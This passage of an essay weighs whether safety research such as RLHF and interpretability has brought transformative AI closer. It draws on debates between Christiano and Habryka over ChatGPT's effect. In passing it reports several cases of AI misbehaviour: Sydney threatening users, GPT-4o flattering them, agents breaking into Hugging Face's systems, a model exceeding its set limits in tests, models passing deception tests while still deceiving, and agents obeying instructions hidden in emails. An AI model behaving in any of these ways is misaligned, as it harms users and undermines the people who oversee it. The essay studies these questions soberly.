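The comment gives two reasons why later time could be worth more. Researchers can study dangerous behaviour better in systems that are close to being dangerous, and more people will be working on safety by then. It still concludes that faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful on balance, though less harmful than people would think if they ignored the overhang.

Conjecture replies that there is no clear line between removing an overhang and discovering a new capability. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to reason step by step. According to Conjecture, a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew the technique for years, and developers started training models to use it once it became public. A commenter disputes this history and thinks that the technique spread when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that the delay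 therefore had almost no effect on timelines.

Conjecture also argues that nobody knows which capabilities are safe in which models, so every capability researchers draw out carries some risk of catastrophe. Because money and prestige favour capabilities work, Conjecture wants much stronger evidence before anyone speeds up AI for the sake of safety. Shah answered that the safety researchers he knows feel pressure in the opposite direction. Part of this dispute is about a different activity, because Conjecture says it worries mainly about deliberate acceleration and less about the side effects of safety projects.

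The overhang argument works best under fairly strict conditions set out by another commenter: somebody must be almost certain to remove the overhang eventually, and removing it early must not lead to more investment or new ideas. The commenter imagines a button that makes half of all the remaining progress happen at once, then stops research until the field would have caught up. Pressing it gives safety researchers years with more advanced systems without changing the final date. A real discovery is different because research continues afterwards.

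A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, described a preliminary look at whether large advances lead to slower progress later. Progress might follow a trend that depends only on time, so that a big advance today doesn't bring the next one closer, or advances might arrive at random and accumulate, so that a big advance brings later milestones forward. The group looked at data on AI and other technologies and found no sign that a large advance changed the later percentage rate of progress. That counts against the overhang argument, but the dataset was small and the group did no rigorous statistics.

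How much of a delay lasts probably depends on what it delays. If nobody works on a prompting technique this year, developers can add it to all their models within weeks once they learn about it, so most of the delay disappears. But if investors postpone a chip factory, developers can't make up the lost time so quickly. The overhang argument is therefore stronger for techniques that developers can adopt quickly than for projects that affect investment, but it is weaker if such a technique would itself have attracted investment.

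### Adding up many small effects

Conjecture warns that if every alignment researcher treated her own contribution as negligible, the contributions "would quickly add up". Suppose the 600 technical safety researchers form 100 teams of six, each with the usual access to chips, alongside 6,000 capabilities researchers. The table shows how much time the 100 teams together would save in one year if they all had the same relevance.

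| Relevance | One team | All 100 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 minutes | 18 hours |
| 1 | 1.8 hours | 7 days |
| 10 | 18 hours | 2 months |

The last figure is less than 100 times the effect of one team because research effort has diminishing returns. It would mean that safety researchers contributed ten times as much to capabilities as people who worked on capabilities deliberately, which is hard to believe of the whole field. Still, the field could move the date by a total of a week for every year of work, which would add up to more than two months over a decade if none of the lead faded.

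Conjecture is right that 100 negligible effects can add up to a significant one, but the benefits add up in the same way. If each project does ten times as much good as harm, so do all 100 together. Adding up the effects changes the decision only if people count each project's small benefit but round its small harm down to zero.

The projects will also differ in relevance. Suppose 99 of the teams save 11 minutes each, while the last finds a lasting 5 per cent gain in effective compute that nobody else would have found. That team saves 6.6 days, about nine times as much as the other 99 combined. Identifying that one project before its team publishes, if anyone can, would then achieve much more than asking every team to avoid side effects.

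## What did research on human feedback and the release of ChatGPT do to timelines?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-documented case of safety research that may have brought transformative AI closer. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, whose release on 30 November 2022 set off a rush of investment. Two months later, Christiano (2023) defended his part in RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, challenged him in the comments, and the two exchanged estimates of its effect in dollars and weeks.

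### From safety research to a product

Christiano first wrote about training AI with human feedback in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it to act in ways they rated highly. Most researchers he talked to considered this impractical because human judgements are expensive. He expected the simple version to eventually have problems, since people often can't tell whether an action will have good consequences. But he wanted a working version so that researchers could study its failures and develop better methods.

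Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered simulating human feedback with a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. The first project trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Christiano also tried a prototype with LSTM language models that year, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 his colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving moved to DeepMind, and the team improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

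The product was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained it in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised training, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings.
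3. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the reward model's scores to adjust it by reinforcement learning.

Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues present the project as alignment research, but they also argue that, for these customers, spending more on alignment would be better value than training larger models. So by early 2022, OpenAI's researchers knew the method was commercially useful.

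### What did RLHF add to GPT-3?

Christiano and Habryka disagree about whether supervised training, the first of the three steps, would have been enough. Ouyang and colleagues measured the difference by asking people which of two answers they preferred. All the models in the table have 175 billion parameters.

| InstructGPT compared with | How often people preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
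| GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised training only | 73% |

Reinforcement learning clearly improved the answers. A preference rate of 85 per cent means odds of 5.7 to 1, and 73 per cent means about 2.8 to 1. If the odds multiply from one step to the next, supervised training contributed a factor of about 2 and reinforcement learning a factor of 2.8. On a log scale, reinforcement learning then accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the improvement. This split is rough, because the same calculation would place GPT-3 with a good prompt slightly above the supervised model, while other results in the paper place it below.

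The comparison also favours RLHF somewhat, because InstructGPT was trained using the contractors' rankings as well as their written answers. Spending the money for those rankings on more written answers instead might have closed part of the gap.

How much RLHF improved GPT-3 depends on what we measure. People preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. But RLHF at first lowered scores on several standard language benchmarks, and the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training. A study that tracked only those benchmarks would have found no algorithmic progress. If RLHF moved the date of transformative AI, it probably did so mainly through products and the money they attracted.

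RLHF also took little compute. The final training of InstructGPT used about 1.6 per cent as much as the original training of GPT-3, so cost would not have stopped another large company from doing the same.

### Why did ChatGPT succeed?

Habryka argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He also thought other companies had been slow to see its value. A year and a half had passed since GPT-3, he wrote, and no other capabilities lab had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which he set aside because many of its staff came from OpenAI. (In fact, nearly two and a half years separated GPT-3 from ChatGPT, which helps his argument.)

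Christiano thought other differences mattered much more than training on human feedback. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users, whereas its earlier models were mainly for software developers. ChatGPT was also free and easy to use, and it came as a shock because most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He also pointed out that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3. He expected that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used only supervised training on good dialogues.

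The people who built ChatGPT support parts of both accounts. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said that ChatGPT scored similarly to earlier models on standard benchmarks but was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike, who then led the alignment team, said that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. Both statements fit Christiano's view that access mattered more than new capabilities. Liam Fedus, another developer, said that adding conversational data had helped a great deal. OpenAI could have used such data in supervised training too.

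But Leike also said that OpenAI had made the model "more aligned with what humans want to do with it", and Heaven calls RLHF the product's "secret sauce". Sandhini Agarwal, who works on policy at OpenAI, said that the model learned from its training on human preferences to refuse many requests. These refusals may have made the model easier to offer to the public.

Developers may have had very little time with a model like ChatGPT before the public did. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* noted that text-davinci-003, which was trained with full RLHF, reached developers only a few days before ChatGPT. Its predecessor, text-davinci-002, did not use reinforcement learning. That would weaken the argument that the chat interface must have made the difference, which assumes that developers had models trained with RLHF for a year and the public hardly noticed.

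ChatGPT's success surprised its makers as well. Schulman had expected it to gain a following but not to become so popular, and Leike said they didn't understand why it had spread so quickly. Their surprise counts against an argument that Habryka recalled Christiano making before the launch, though Habryka said he might have misremembered it. The argument was that if a lack of RLHF were really holding back commercial use, more capabilities researchers would already have been working on it. But even the people closest to the product failed to predict its success, so other researchers' lack of interest was weak evidence that RLHF had little commercial value.

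### Was there a good product without RLHF?

Christiano cited comparisons of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 as evidence that RLHF made a real but modest difference. One commenter, however, had found text-davinci-002's dialogue unimpressive in small Turing tests, and thought ChatGPT was much better when he tried it on the day it came out.

Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI noted that it might train different models on different data, so text-davinci-003 could have had other advantages. Human ratings also shaped text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained to imitate model-written answers that people had rated highly. Some researchers count that as a form of RLHF. If we do too, the comparison measures the gain from one kind of RLHF over another, and can't show how a chatbot would have performed without any research on human feedback.

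In February 2023, Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing Chat as a better test. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its early users. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, RLHF determined whether a chatbot could succeed as a product, because the best available alternative had produced something "economically unviable".

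Others doubted that Sydney represented the best alternative. One commenter noted that it repeated itself much more than text-davinci-002 or LaMDA, an earlier Google chatbot, even though neither used RLHF. That suggests Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Habryka considered this plausible but was sceptical, and offered to bet that more supervised training wouldn't fix the problem. It also isn't certain that Sydney lacked RLHF. OpenAI told Heaven only that Bing used a next-generation model, customised by Microsoft, that incorporated advances from ChatGPT.

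Sydney does show a limit of the comparisons Christiano relied on. A test on ordinary requests measures the typical answer, but a large company may care more about the worst answers that hostile users can provoke. Another commenter guessed that RLHF helped modestly with giving good answers and much more with avoiding bad ones. If so, supervised training could come close to RLHF in average quality, and a company might still be unwilling to release the resulting model.

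Google's experience fits this explanation. According to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2025 that the company had a chatbot before ChatGPT but that it still had too many problems to release. He meant LaMDA, which one of Google's engineers had believed was sentient. Four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Google's research vice-president Zoubin Ghahramani said that giving people such tools without controls would not be responsible "at this stage" (Fortune, 2023). Google could build an impressive chatbot without RLHF, but it wasn't satisfied with how the chatbot behaved. It is unclear whether RLHF would have satisfied Google, since the company also had more to lose from a public mistake than OpenAI did.

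### Ten billion dollars of investment

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. He thought most of this investment would come from Google and the wider industry, which ChatGPT had pushed into a race, rather than from investors in OpenAI.

Christiano objected that if we credited every important event in this way, together they would explain far more than 100 per cent of the variation in AI investment. He listed other candidates for credit, including the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the invention of the Transformer and the release of GPT-3.

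A commenter replied that counterfactual effects can add up to more than the total. If two founders start a company and neither would have done so alone, each one's counterfactual effect is the whole company, and the two effects sum to twice its value. Shapley values would give each founder half, but they divide credit for the company instead of measuring what would be lost without each founder. A large counterfactual effect for ChatGPT is therefore compatible with equally large effects for Microsoft and the Transformer. Christiano's objection is a good reason to be wary of calling every event decisive, but it can't show that a particular estimate is too high.

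Christiano himself later corrected the arithmetic in Habryka's favour. When causes are independent, their variances add, and variance is measured in squared units. Suppose AI investment typically departs from its expected level by $100 billion. A hundred independent events could each have shifted it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100², whereas simple addition would allow only ten.

Habryka based his figure on a guess that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google. He also guessed that the total varied by about 50 per cent from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. Product success would then account for $50–125 billion of the variation. Of that, $10 billion is 8 to 20 per cent, a modest share for the most successful AI product of the period. The share is smaller still if calculated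 using variances, between about 0.6 and 4 per cent.

Another commenter thought the total was far too high, and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies. Christiano had also been thinking of a smaller total. Once he understood how broadly Habryka defined AI investment, he said he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had raised it by 2 to 5 per cent. After a report that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half, which would make it about $15 billion.

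### From dollars to weeks

Both men then turned the investment into time. Their figures are guesses, and Christiano said that he hadn't thought about his much.

| Change | Whose guess | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5% more total AI investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks earlier |
| 2–5% more for a single year | Christiano | Less than a week earlier |
| No release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks later |
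| Extra investment and racing because of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks earlier |

A simple calculation roughly supports Christiano's guess of less than a week for a single year. If progress rose in proportion to investment, 2 to 5 per cent more investment would put the field 7 to 18 days ahead after a year. With an elasticity of 0.5, the lead would be 4 to 9 days.

Habryka's estimate is higher than Christiano's for two reasons. First, he thought the money that followed ChatGPT would aim more directly at general AI than most AI investment does, so each dollar would speed up progress three to five times as much. He called this multiplier a random guess with huge uncertainty. Multiplying Christiano's 1–2 weeks by it gives 3–10 weeks. Second, he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much more intense, which accounts for the rest of his estimate.

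Habryka also worried about the race because he considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the existing AI labs, and thought regulation would be harder to pass once both were competing. A commenter expected regulation to become easier to pass, since large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and a sudden run of AI breakthroughs might make the public demand it. If the commenter was right, ChatGPT could have slowed some later progress, an effect that none of the estimates in the table explicitly includes.

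### Would the rush have started anyway?

Google changed course after ChatGPT. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* recalls reports that its managers declared a "code red" and that Pichai moved teams to AI development. Google opened a waiting list for its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. Fortune reported in April that a factual error in a Bard demonstration had cut Google's value by $100 billion. An employee quoted by Fortune in March called the launch a "knee-jerk reaction", but Pichai disagreed, noting that Google had worked on AI for a long time. Habryka was therefore right that ChatGPT started a race, but that alone doesn't show how much later the race would have begun without it.

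Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "a few months down the line" without ChatGPT. Bard reached the public less than four months after ChatGPT, so on his account the launch date may hardly have changed, though he has an interest in saying that Google was close behind. Google made larger changes when it began its Gemini models and merged its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. According to Business Insider (2024), Pichai admitted that year that the public's sudden interest surprised him and that he had "a different sense of the trajectory in mind". Without ChatGPT, Google might therefore still have launched its chatbot but invested more slowly.

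GPT-4, the other big release of those months, was already in development before ChatGPT came out. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023) reports that OpenAI had spent all of 2022 working towards GPT-4, and that only two weeks before ChatGPT's release, it told its staff to release a chatbot. GPT-4 followed in mid-March 2023 (Kahn, 2023, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*). Christiano had predicted in January that even without ChatGPT, people would have seen how capable language models were by GPT-4's release at the latest.

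If he was right, and investors would have reacted to GPT-4 just as they did to ChatGPT, the rush began about 15 weeks early. Transformative AI would then arrive at most 15 weeks sooner, provided the drivers help and never hinder one another. If only compute gained the full 15 weeks, it would arrive about nine weeks sooner, using the growth rates from the earlier calculation. Christiano's estimate implies that between 7 and 27 per cent of the head start lasts, while Habryka's implies that at least half does.

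This limit depends on how people would have reacted to GPT-4 if ChatGPT hadn't come first. OpenAI released GPT-4 to an audience that already knew ChatGPT, so we can't tell from its reception what would have happened without ChatGPT. If OpenAI had offered GPT-4 only to developers, the public might have ignored it as they had GPT-3. If another year had passed before a similar success, ChatGPT could have moved the date by up to a year.

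Microsoft's investment raises the same problem. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) describes a $10 billion deal with OpenAI, which matches Habryka's figure. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was already urging his staff to use OpenAI's models because of the success of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. ChatGPT may have increased or hastened the investment, but it wasn't Microsoft's only reason to invest. The hundreds of billions of dollars that companies now spend each year don't establish ChatGPT's effect either, because spending would have grown enormously whether the rush began in November 2022 or some months later.

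### How much of this was due to the early research?

Habryka thought RLHF deserved half the credit for ChatGPT. If so, his estimate of ChatGPT's effect on timelines implies that RLHF research brought transformative AI forward by 4 to 8 weeks. This assumes that OpenAI would have had no good substitute for RLHF when it released ChatGPT.

Christiano thought somebody would certainly have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. His example was Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano expected Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka found the example unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial use. Habryka wanted to see teams at other companies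 that had developed it without Christiano's influence. Teams that adopted RLHF after ChatGPT can't provide that evidence, because they all had OpenAI's example to follow.

In a footnote added long after the post, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent from 2017 to 2020, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of three and a half years is about four days. That is still about 15 times as much acceleration per year as from the six-person project in the earlier calculation.

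He considered this a substantial acceleration for one person to cause, but not a major harm. He argued that so few people were working to reduce AI risks in 2018 that the world lost little safety work by reaching a moment like ChatGPT a week sooner.

Another commenter saw a dilemma in this defence. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's research did no harm but also no good. If they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even when it is bound to happen, and that most scientific work has this kind of effect. The commenter is right that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the benefits of Christiano's research shrink as well as the harms. But they needn't shrink equally. Having RLHF a year earlier could greatly help researchers who use the time to study how it fails, while barely changing when advanced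 AI arrives.

How much the head start helped safety depends on what researchers did with it. Christiano conceded that he had wrongly expected more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to start working on fairly small language models. They needed models about a hundred times larger, so most of the follow-up work had to wait. He called this the most compelling argument that his research had achieved little, because safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and worked on something else in the meantime.

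## Which safety projects could speed up or slow down AI most?

The six-person project in the earlier calculation brought transformative AI 1.8 hours closer. Some safety work could have a much larger effect because it leads to a better algorithm, makes a product fit to sell, or changes what investors and researchers do, though some of it delays AI instead.

### From interpretability to new architectures

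Interpretability researchers study how a trained model produces its answers. In 2022, a group at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. If a text has already mentioned Marie Curie, an induction head helps the model predict "Curie" the next time it reaches "Marie". The group argued that induction heads account for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

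Other researchers soon used the finding to design an alternative to the Transformer. A Transformer's attention layers compare every word with every other word, so doubling the length of a text quadruples their work. A state space model reads the text in order and keeps a summary of fixed size:

x_i = A·x_(i−1) + B·u_i

y_i = C·x_i + D·u_i

Here u_i is the current input, x_i is the summary and y_i is the output. The model learns A, B, C and D during training. The computation it needs grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but in 2022 such models were worse than Transformers at predicting language.

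In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason by testing small models on two artificial tasks from induction-head research. In the induction task, the model must recall which symbol followed a special marker. In associative recall, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and should answer "2". Existing state space models did badly on the first task and made many mistakes on the second.

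The researchers then designed a layer, H3, that could do both. It joins two state space models with multiplications. The first model keeps the last few symbols. When "2" arrives just after "a", a multiplication passes the "2" to the second model, which stores it. When "a" appears again, another multiplication outputs the "2".

The last two columns below give perplexity on ordinary web text, where lower is better, for larger models with about 125 million parameters.

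| Layer | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (Transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

Without attention, H3 closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between Gated State Spaces and the Transformer. But when the researchers added two attention layers to both H3 and Gated State Spaces, H3's advantage shrank to 0.2 points, and both designs beat the Transformer. Adding a little attention therefore provided most of the improvement that had come from the interpretability finding.

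*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3, again using test tasks from interpretability research. Its design matched a 335-million-parameter Transformer using 20 per cent less training compute. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) then let B and C depend on the current input, so that the model can keep or discard information selectively. Gu and Dao drew on induction heads for intuition and on H3 for part of the design.

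When safety researchers discussed H3 in 2023, some doubted that designs like it would be used in the best models. Since then, Mamba layers have at least been used in very large models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model with 550 billion parameters that combines Mamba layers with attention. NVIDIA claims that it produces text five times as fast as other leading open models with similar accuracy, though the company changed other parts of the design too.

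*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much such hybrids help. It compares a hybrid with 7 billion parameters to Olmo 3, a very similar Transformer. The hybrid reached the same prediction error with 35 per cent less compute and the same MMLU score with 49 per cent less. At the growth rates used earlier, transformative AI would arrive two to three months sooner if every developer made a lasting saving of that size.

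Interpretability deserves only a small part of the credit for that saving. The new layers in Olmo Hybrid extend DeltaNet, which was designed in 2021, a year before the induction-head study. The test tasks also had older origins. *Zoology* (2023) traces research on associative recall to 1969 and notes that researchers were testing neural networks on artificial versions of the task by 2014. Researchers could have found the weakness of state space models without knowing about induction heads.

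In the earlier calculation, a method that doubles effective compute saved about ten days if it was found a year early. The 49 per cent saving nearly doubles effective compute, so if interpretability brought hybrids forward by a month, it moved the date by less than a day.

### Should researchers publish interpretability work?

H3 contributed to a debate about whether interpretability researchers should keep some findings private. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan describe three ways such work could advance capabilities. It could directly produce a better model, inspire someone else's design, or give developers tools that show more quickly whether a change has worked. They knew of no attempt to make a model more interpretable that had also made it more capable. They knew of only two capabilities papers with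 interpretability as a core motivation, both of which cited induction heads.

This record may be a poor guide to the future. Hobbhahn and Chan expect interpretability to become useful for capabilities about as quickly as it becomes useful for safety, so it may have done little harm so far because it was too primitive to be much use for either. One researcher they consulted thought reliably detecting deception might require enough understanding to write a model as good as GPT-2 by hand. He expected anyone with that much understanding to see large improvements that developers had missed.

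Stephen Casper, another contributor, pointed out that most techniques that make models more interpretable also make them perform worse. Neel Nanda, who studies interpretability, opposed secrecy because he wanted a large field that includes academics. He thought choosing what to study mattered more than deciding what to publish, since a project that would be harmful to publish is usually the wrong project to start.

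It is also unclear how much this research has improved safety. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) credits work on induction heads with improving state space models but could not name a comparable success in safety. He gives the example of a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it without examining the model's internal workings. Potts was writing in August 2025, and research like this can take many years to produce useful results.

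Hobbhahn and Chan recommend showing risky findings to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. This would sacrifice relatively little of the direct benefit to safety, because most of it comes from a small community that could read the work privately. But young researchers need publications to get jobs, and outsiders can't correct or build on work they haven't seen. Staged publication therefore makes most sense for the few findings that would change how developers train models.

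### Safety benchmarks and general capability

A safety team can also advance capabilities by choosing the wrong benchmark to improve. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested dozens of chat models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability and training compute. A developer could improve its score on such a benchmark just by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety.

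However, a correlation across models doesn't establish what happens when a team works on the benchmark directly, because a project's side effects depend on how the team improves the score. Suppose larger models give fewer false answers because they know more. A team could get the same improvement by teaching a small model to admit when it doesn't know, which would make it no better at mathematics or programming.

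More recent studies find a weaker connection. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests of AI agents, including how often they comply with harmful requests after a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards. Among models from the same organisation, the rank correlation between capability and safety averaged +0.26 for jailbreaks and −0.14 for misaligned behaviour. (A correlation of 1 would mean that more capable models were always safer, and −1 the opposite.)

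After adjusting for capability, the organisation that built a model still accounted for roughly a third of the variation in safety on one measure and more than half on the other. Developers can therefore make equally capable models behave quite differently. This suggests that much of the work that prevents harmful behaviour has low relevance in the sense used earlier, because it does little to improve algorithms for other tasks. The estimates are imprecise, though. For misaligned behaviour, the interval around the overall correlation includes −0.44, which would mean a moderately strong tendency for more capable models to behave worse.

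*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to test the same capability usually rank models in a similar order. But benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often disagree with others of the same kind, and some pairs rank models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders. The paper doesn't treat this as proof that the tests are bad, since a concept like bias may cover several different things. Anyone judging a project's side effects therefore has to look at the particular test it uses rather than rely on the test's label.

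### Agents that do safety research

A method developed for safety may also be useful for capabilities unchanged. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which date from August 2026, are AI agents that do alignment research. An agent that can propose, run and interpret alignment experiments could do the same for experiments on a new training method.

Such agents may even help capabilities research more than safety research. They work best when a score shows whether an attempt succeeded, and capabilities researchers have many such scores, including prediction error and the cost of running a model. It is much harder to score an argument about whether a future system would deceive people. However, safety research often needs less compute, so extra labour may help it more.

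If tools from this work made the whole field 0.1 per cent faster for five years, they would save 1.8 days, as much as 24 ordinary projects would. The real effect is probably smaller, because developers were already using agents heavily for capabilities research. One more agent built by a safety team adds little unless it solves a problem that other teams haven't.

### Making models fit to sell

Safety work can help a company sell a model even if it doesn't make the model more capable. Much of RLHF's effect came from making models easier to sell, and Google held back its early chatbot because of how it behaved. A bank may refuse to let an agent handle payments until the agent reliably ignores instructions hidden in emails. Solving this problem could open a large market without making the agent more intelligent.

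Suppose a safeguard lets a company release a product earlier and earn $1 billion that nobody in the industry would otherwise have earned. If the company spends it all on chips and data centres, the world's supply of AI compute will reach any given level about eight hours sooner, using the figures given earlier. Transformative AI will arrive less than eight hours sooner, because the money doesn't advance algorithms by the same amount. The effect is also smaller if customers would otherwise have bought a rival's product or if the company would soon have found another safeguard.

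Another team is more likely to develop the same safeguard if it has commercial value. A company losing sales because its agents follow hidden instructions will assign engineers to the problem whether or not safety researchers work on it. Safety research therefore affects timelines most when it solves a problem whose commercial importance companies haven't yet recognised, as seems to have happened with RLHF before ChatGPT.

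### Evaluations and publicity

Researchers who test what AI can do may increase investment in it by reporting that it can do more than people thought. Christiano argued in 2023 that sharing information about language models' capabilities reduces risk overall, even if it increases investment. Governments and developers can prepare better when they know what models can do. He also thought that faster progress on agents built from existing models was less worrying than it seemed, partly because it uses up a capability overhang, the gap between what existing models could do and what people have got them to do so far.

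One objection is that investors can act on good results faster than governments can. A company can order more chips within weeks, while a law may take years. Another worry, from Hobbhahn and Chan, is that if researchers release their tests for deception, developers will train models to pass them, and the models may still deceive people in ways the tests don't cover. They suggest holding back some safety tests.

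An evaluation would need to reach many investors to have much effect. A lasting 1 per cent increase in training compute brings the date forward by 1.3 days. The industry's spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, so 1 per cent is nearly $10 billion, about as much as Habryka first thought ChatGPT had attracted. METR's time-horizon graph could conceivably have had that much influence, because it measures progress in hours of skilled work, which investors can easily relate to wages. But investors also see revenue, product launches and the developers' own benchmark results, so the graph's effect would be hard to isolate.

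Evaluations can also discourage investment. METR's finding that early-2025 models slowed experienced programmers down gave companies a reason to doubt claims that AI makes workers more productive. A research group that publishes whatever it finds will sometimes increase enthusiasm and sometimes reduce it. A demonstration designed to impress people is more likely to attract money, even if its makers want to alarm the audience.

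### Where safety researchers go to work

Training programmes in AI safety teach people to run experiments on language models, a skill that capabilities teams also need. The programmes' effect on AI progress depends on how many graduates work on capabilities but would have done something else without the training. Counting all the graduates who join companies like OpenAI and Anthropic would exaggerate this effect, because these companies also employ safety researchers.

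Suppose ten graduates of a programme join the 6,000 people assumed earlier to be doing the research behind the most capable models. With the same elasticity and enough chips, they bring the date forward by about three hours for each year they work there. If the companies would otherwise have hired people nine-tenths as productive, the figure falls to 18 minutes. An exceptional graduate could matter much more than the average. Programmes can also draw people out of capabilities work, and Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that excitement about interpretability might do this for some researchers.

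Founding a company can have a far greater effect because it influences research, compute, products and people at once. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic with safety as a stated aim, and it is now one of the leading developers. Much of this activity would have happened at other companies without Anthropic, since they would have hired many of its researchers, bought many of its chips and served many of its customers.

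If Anthropic's existence has given the field 5 per cent more training compute and 5 per cent better algorithms than it would otherwise have had, transformative AI will arrive about 13 days sooner, or about seven weeks sooner if both figures are 20 per cent. These percentages are guesses, and the estimates leave out any benefit from having a more cautious company among the leaders. Even with the 5 per cent figures, founding a developer shifts timelines about as much as 175 ordinary safety projects.

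### Safety findings that stopped work

In 2026, safety problems delayed work at two leading developers. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

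Two weeks is nearly 190 times the effect of the ordinary project, but a two-week pause at one developer delays the whole field by less than two weeks. If OpenAI produces a quarter of the field's progress and the paused training was a third of its work, the pause delays the field by about 28 hours. The delay is shorter if OpenAI's researchers used the time for other experiments, or if the company later trained for longer to catch up.

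The pause could matter more if OpenAI were going to build transformative AI first. A lasting two-week delay at OpenAI would then delay transformative AI by two weeks, unless a rival was less than two weeks behind. If a rival was five days behind, the delay would be five days. Pausing several developers at the same time would therefore do more than pausing them at different times, because the others could take the lead during each separate pause.

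Shelving a release affects AI progress differently from pausing training. OpenAI loses revenue from GPT-6.1 Astra, but some customers will buy from Anthropic or Google instead, so the industry may lose much less. OpenAI's researchers may also be able to keep using the model. The delay to capabilities research could then be small, even though outsiders wait months for a better product.

These delays can't all count as effects of safety projects. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI would have been under pressure to act even with no safety researchers. GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case, because internal tests revealed the problem. A testing team that delays the whole field by even one day offsets about 13 ordinary projects. Once a team fixes the problem, the release can go ahead, so the same safety programme may first slow AI down and later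 speed it up.

### Is it enough to advance safety more than capabilities?

Researchers sometimes defend a project by saying it helps safety more than it helps capabilities. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejects this argument because some safety research has to happen in sequence, with each idea depending on the one before.

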